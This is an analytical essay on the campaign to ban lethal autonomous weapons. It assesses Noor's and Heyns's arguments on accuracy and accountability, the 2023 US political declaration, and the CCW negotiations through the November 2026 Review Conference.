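Heyns did not endorse that conclusion. In the next paragraph of the report, he says that robots lack common sense, compassion and an understanding of people's intentions. He also warned that governments might go to war more readily if machines did the fighting, so that total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. His moratorium was to last until states had agreed an international framework. Noor still had to answer the argument, though, because Heyns's opinion does not refute it.

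Noor replied that machines make no decisions. People design and program them, and in doing so they build human faults into the weapon, which cause harm later, "at a time and place far removed" from the programmer. Noor called the result "mechanical slaughter", a phrase Heyns himself had used at the Human Rights Council in 2013, according to The Washington Times (2013).

This is a good answer on malice, because the person who chooses a weapon's target profile may be prejudiced even though the weapon is not. Noor could have added that a massacre by soldiers needs many people to obey, and some may refuse. Heyns cited the observation that robots do not question their commanders. A leader with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer willing helpers, which gives some support to Noor's claim that human shortcomings would appear in "exponentially greater ways".

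An engineer's prejudices can end up in a weapon's software, but an engineer's fears do not, and nobody programs a weapon to panic. Noor's reply therefore leaves open whether a machine would kill fewer civilians by mistake. Heyns (2017) later separated two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?", and Noor mostly answered the second. Noor conceded to RSIL that AI could improve military accuracy, tracking and detection.

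A better reply would have been that much of the humane case supports remote control just as well. An operator who steers a robot from a safe distance has no need to shoot first either, and can use the same sensors. Compared with remote control, autonomy mainly adds faster reactions and the ability to keep fighting when the enemy cuts the radio link. Those are large military advantages, but they do little to protect a civilian whom the weapon has mistaken for a fighter.

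For now, the evidence on accuracy supports Noor's case. GIGA says that the autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. Human Rights Watch goes further and finds it implausible that machines could ever make the necessary judgements. That prediction is risky, because AI has often proved similar ones wrong. If it proves wrong too, supporters of the ban will have to rely on arguments about dignity and proliferation, and may have to accept some avoidable civilian deaths as a result of the ban.

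### Who is responsible?

Noor gives only part of a theory of accountability. He calls for traceability in his February 2023 article on the American declaration, and in the RSIL interview he points to the gap in time and place between the programmer and the killing. The 2025 report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic contains a fuller argument.

Its authors accept that courts could probably convict anyone who used or built an autonomous weapon with the clear intention of killing unlawfully. They are more concerned with unlawful killings that nobody intended or foresaw. They think command responsibility, the obvious legal tool, fits these cases badly. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But an operator often cannot foresee what an uncontrolled weapon will do, so cannot prevent it,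 and a machine cannot be punished.

Suing the manufacturer is no easier. American law generally protects a defence contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A separate exception protects contractors from claims over harm to people against whom the military directs force in combat. Few victims of a foreign war could afford to sue anyway. The authors conclude that this would leave an "accountability gap", in which nobody could be punished and little would deter further killings.

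The opposing view is that the commander who deploys the weapon remains responsible. The American declaration of February 2023, as quoted by InDepthNews (2023), calls for accountability "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Noor's own premise supports this view. Human Rights Watch compares the weapon to a subordinate who makes autonomous choices, but Noor insists that machines don't make choices. If Noor is right, the commander has used a weapon, much as if he had fired a mortar, and no doctrine about subordinates is needed.

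Knowing whom to investigate does not settle whether they are guilty. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. A commander who honestly expected the weapon to hit tanks may have committed no crime when it hits a bus. The same is true of a pilot who bombs the wrong building because of bad intelligence, so this gap in criminal responsibility existed before autonomous weapons. They widen it because more unforeseeable events can occur between the human decision and the death.

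The law could narrow the gap by holding commanders responsible for the decision to launch. Under a rule like the draft's paragraph 32, which covers effects that users cannot anticipate, a commander who claimed that the attack was unforeseeable would be admitting a breach. That breach would be a crime only if states also attached penalties to it. Heyns suggested naming the responsible person in advance, fitting recording devices and reviewing the footage after every lethal use. He also wanted more emphasis on the responsibility of states, which could owe compensation even when no individual is guilty.

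Most of this depends on traceability, which Noor asked for and governments removed from the final text in September 2026. Heyns noted that good records could make a robot's actions easier to investigate than a soldier's. Human Rights Watch objects that nobody can currently reconstruct how a deep learning system reached its decision. But a court judging the launch would mainly need to know what the commander understood about the weapon, where he sent it and for how long. It would need the same records whether the weapon targeted tanks or people, so accountability is a better argument for Noor's first ban, and for regulating the weapons that remain legal, than for the ban on targeting people.

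## Why does Noor reject non-binding principles?

Noor rejected non-binding principles mainly because they leave each military to decide what its own autonomous weapons may do. He also suspected that governments use them to prevent a treaty. The Stop Killer Robots coalition kept this position after he left. In February 2026, it told a summit on military AI that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

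### The American declaration

The US State Department unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. It has twelve sets of "best practices", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account from the American Society of International Law. Under these, endorsing states should, among other things, test their systems rigorously, take steps to avoid unintended consequences, minimise unintended bias and meet their existing legal obligations. The declaration covers military AI in general, not only weapons.

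Noor's article mostly lists what the declaration lacked. The declaration did not ban weapons outside meaningful human control or weapons that target people. It did not specify which limits a weapon needs on time, area or scale of force. It also left out predictability and the other four qualities Noor lists, and it created no legal duties.

Most of this is fair. The promise of rigorous testing helps somewhat with reliability, but it doesn't commit any government to a minimum standard. A government that had endorsed the declaration could run a tank-hunting drone over a front line with villages along it for six hours or six days without breaking any specific promise, as long as it had tested the drone and believed the attacks were lawful.

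Noor's last complaint was that the declaration was weaker than the proposal the United States had written with five allies at the UN, which accepted both prohibitions and regulations. The six governments' joint text at that time was a March 2022 paper, *Principles and Good Practices*. In May 2023 the six and Poland proposed draft articles that included a section on prohibited weapons. *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* (Trumbull 2024) quotes a working paper by the United States and nine other countries that would allow states to develop autonomous weapons only if their effects are "capable of being anticipated and controlled". That condition would rule out some weapons at the design stage, and the declaration's best practices include no such rule. Noor was right that the United States had offered more detail in Geneva.

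The gap between the 2022 paper and the declaration is smaller than Noor made it sound. The seven governments presented their draft articles as a clarification of what humanitarian law already requires, and the declaration also called on states to obey that law. The 2022 paper was no more binding than the declaration, so the United States had retreated on detail without changing its legal commitment. The comparison is also awkward for the campaign, which three months later dismissed a restatement of existing law as worthless.

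Noor's post calling the American position the "most backwards" in years is an overstatement even by his own account. His article said that neither the American position nor Russia's proposal offered new rules, and in July 2022 he had named Russia as the only state whose proposal lacked prohibitions and regulations.

The announcement's timing was another grievance, because it came a week before a conference in Costa Rica at which Latin American and Caribbean governments were due to call for a treaty. A campaign official called the declaration "an attempt to radically undermine global effort" towards one. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) records that 32 states in the region still called for urgent treaty negotiations, and that a summit of Ibero-American leaders endorsed the call in March.

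### The "meaningless tautology"

The campaign made its other main attack on weak texts in the unsigned article of May 2023, which criticized the newly adopted *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (UN Group of Governmental Experts, 2023). The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, had circulated a stronger draft two weeks earlier, but governments cut it down in private sessions that ended at one in the morning.

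| Subject | Damico's draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | Once activated, they identify, select, track and apply force to targets "without further human intervention" | None |
| Prohibition | No deployment or use if effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as the law requires | No use if "incapable of being used in compliance with" the law |
| Predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable, traceable | Included | Omitted |
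| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | Included, "where appropriate" | Included, with discretion for states |

The adopted prohibition is close to a tautology. If a weapon has no lawful use, every use of it is already unlawful, and a rule against using it forbids nothing new. Damico's draft also rested on existing law, so a sceptic could call it a restatement too, but it gave lawyers a question to ask about a particular weapon in a particular place. For example, it would cover a Phalanx gun on a city roof, which the adopted prohibition doesn't because the gun can be used lawfully at sea.

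The first ban Noor proposes has the same loophole, but it isn't a tautology, because it sets a standard that existing law does not state in those words.

The campaign also complained that the report "arguably weakens" existing law by letting states decide whether a weapon needs limits on its targets, duration or area. This complaint is less convincing, because Damico's draft, which the campaign said contained "useful policy elements", already required those limits only "where appropriate". In a joint statement, 52 states supported that draft.

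The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shared the criticism of the prohibition. It said the sentence "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks", gives no guidance on which weapons it covers, and applies only to use, so it does nothing to prevent the development of weapons that are unlawful by design. But while the campaign considered the report "hollow", the ICRC said its structure of prohibitions and limitations "could form the basis for new international rules". It called the limits on targets, duration, area and scale important, but noted that military practice already generally reflected them.

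The campaign was judging what ten years of talks had produced, while the Red Cross was considering what diplomats could do with the text next. Later events gave more support to the Red Cross's view. According to Human Rights Watch, the elements that governments adopted in September 2026 describe the weapons and affirm that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It considered them a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations, despite the deletions.

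### The case for softer rules

Two writers who argue for something less than Noor's treaty do not oppose treaties. Charlie Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, expects negotiations and wants the United States to help write the result. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute objects to a "ban or bust" debate in which only a treaty counts as success.

Trumbull's main legal point is that autonomy is a capability, not a class of weapon. A treaty can name an object such as a landmine, but autonomy comes in degrees and may be part of a weapon's navigation, its target identification or both. A weapon that consistently distinguished fighters from civilians would raise few problems under humanitarian law, and even one that could not might be lawful if used far from any town. Trumbull concludes that it is exceedingly difficult to say in advance which weapons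 a treaty should ban. Governments that rely on existing law add that guided weapons generally endanger civilians less than unguided ones, so a treaty that stigmatised the technology could do harm.

Noor's two-tier approach partly addresses this by leaving most autonomous weapons legal, with conditions on their use. It offers no legal argument against a weapon that targets people but reliably spares civilians.

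Another difficulty is that countries define autonomous weapons differently. Trumbull gives the example of France, which reserves the term for fully autonomous systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. The broader definition that most countries and the Red Cross use could cover Israel's Harpy and various missile defences. The same ban would therefore cover very different weapons depending on whose definition the treaty used. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the September 2026 elements include a description that every CCW member accepted. Some of those members may be less willing to accept the same words in a binding treaty.

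The most serious objection is that the major military powers may stay out of a treaty. Trumbull compares a maximal treaty with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose supporters went ahead without the nuclear-armed states. He argues that the ban on anti-personnel mines is a poor precedent because those mines had limited military value, whereas autonomous weapons process data and act far faster than people can. States are spending huge sums on them for that reason. Trumbull writes that a treaty without the major powers might help build a norm but would have "little practical effect for the foreseeable future" in deterring them. It could also end the Geneva discussions and make the militaries outside it more secretive.

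The campaign articles mention new international standards and norms but never explain how these would restrain a state that refused to join. Trumbull gives a better answer than Noor's appeal to the powers' long-term self-interest. He warns that a treaty negotiated without the United States could still damage the country's reputation and complicate its operations with partners, presumably because allies that had joined would be under different rules. That pressure would probably work better on the United States, which usually fights in coalitions, than on Russia.

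Declarations are also quicker to agree on than treaties. The American declaration had no announced endorsers when the American Society of International Law published its account at the end of October 2023, but it had 32 by November, nine months after its launch. The Geneva talks had by then been running for about ten years. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard reports that some policymakers value declarations and legal guidance because they can influence behaviour, create shared understanding and prepare for later law. Others share Noor's worry that accepting a modest result means losing the chance of a better one.

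Neither side has much evidence. Blanchard gives no example of a military that changed what it did with autonomous weapons because of a declaration, and Noor gives none of a declaration that lost the treaty a supporter. But Noor's criticism of the American text's content stands, because the declaration neither named maximum running times nor excluded any targets. A declaration that did either might be worth having even without legal force.

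Trumbull's own proposal is harder for Noor to dismiss because it would be legally binding. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges its members to check whether each new weapon is lawful. The United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel have not joined it, although the United States conducts such reviews as policy. A treaty on reviews, testing and training would create new legal duties for several of the states that matter most, and a voluntary annex could recommend limits on time and area. Trumbull reports that many governments refuse to focus on such measures because they fear legitimising the weapons. Noor's demand for prohibitions aligns him with those governments. His complaint about unenforceable promises does not apply to this plan, so to reject it he would have to show that a treaty without bans is worse than no treaty.

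### One state's veto

Noor's case against the CCW as a forum rests on the consensus rule and on two meetings in 2022.

At the first meeting, in July, Damico circulated a draft with prohibitions and detailed limits, and by Noor's account almost every state spent four days working on it constructively. Russia objected throughout to including any prohibitions or regulations, and praised autonomous weapons as "devoid of weakness inherent in human beings". At 17:15 on the last day, with less than an hour left, Damico returned from private talks with a draft that no longer contained the prohibitions and limits. Russia then refused any further changes, even to the grammar. The other states accepted the text at 22:00.

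The annual meeting in November added no rules to this report and argued mainly about meeting days.

Noor concluded in July that progress in the CCW was "impossible", and that states insisting on keeping the talks there were "complicit in the deadlock". He urged them to find a new forum. In his two 2022 articles, he put nearly all the blame on Russia. By May 2023 the campaign was blaming "a handful of highly militarised States", which is more accurate, since other states also resisted a treaty.

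There were two obvious places to move the talks. Governments had negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at separate conferences, and had drafted the nuclear ban treaty through the UN General Assembly. One hostile state cannot block a text in the same way in either setting, which solves the problem Noor raises, but it can stay away, which is the problem Trumbull raises.

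The veto inside the CCW is also more limited than Noor implied. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members (65 of 128 states) can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, includes this option. Adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus, so a single state could block it even after negotiations began.

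### Votes and head counts

Within months of the campaign's call, on 1 November 2023, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution put the subject on the next year's agenda and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) admits that the resolution did not go as far as calling for negotiations. In 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states voted in favour of a resolution. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 did so on 29 October 2026.

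Those majorities are large and have barely changed. They confirm Noor's view that most governments want action and will discuss it outside Geneva, but they don't show that 163 governments want a treaty. Three years of resolutions have not led to negotiations on one.

Counts of treaty supporters vary much more, because they measure different things. The lowest recent figure is 42, the number of states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The highest Review Conference count is 98, from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 slightly less strongly, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

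| Date | States | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Over 80 | Negotiating new international rules | Noor |
| Mid-2023 | 91 | A legally binding instrument | Noor |
| By October 2024 | More than 100 | A treaty, as necessary, urgent and achievable | Human Rights Watch, quoted by Trumbull |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating from the experts' draft | Reaching Critical Will |
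| September 2026 | 76 | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to one | Stop Killer Robots |

Some totals exceed 120, probably because they include every state that has ever backed a binding instrument in any setting, including states outside the CCW. A single regional statement, like the one in Costa Rica, can add dozens of names. Backing a treaty in principle is also easier than agreeing to start work on a particular text. The count of 76 in 2026 therefore does not mean that 15 of Noor's 91 states had withdrawn their support. Only the 70 CCW members among those 76 counted toward a decision in the CCW.

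### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the Seventh Review Conference, seven governments (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama), with no military power leading them, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days a year, ending in 2028. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority initially backed the 2028 plan. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger result, but his account of the last night is the most detailed.

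By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. On Friday the planned protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text on the screen at around two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

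JURIST reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, lists the country among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The US position had changed little since the declaration that Noor attacked. Russia maintained that existing law already governs autonomous weapons.

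The conference's final document gives the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. In the previous mandate, from 2023, states had asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), so the experts now have to write the instrument itself. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

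Noor's claim that progress in the CCW was "impossible" was therefore wrong as stated. In four years the same forum, under the same rule, agreed on a description of the weapons, a set of elements and a mandate to draft an instrument. But he has so far been right about binding rules, which were what he cared about. António Guterres had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, and they ended the year without agreeing to negotiate one. The final night also followed the pattern Noor had described in 2022, when a majority text lost its prohibitions in a closed the room. Russia and the United States can each block a binding protocol in 2028, unless its supporters use Article 8 or take the draft to another forum.
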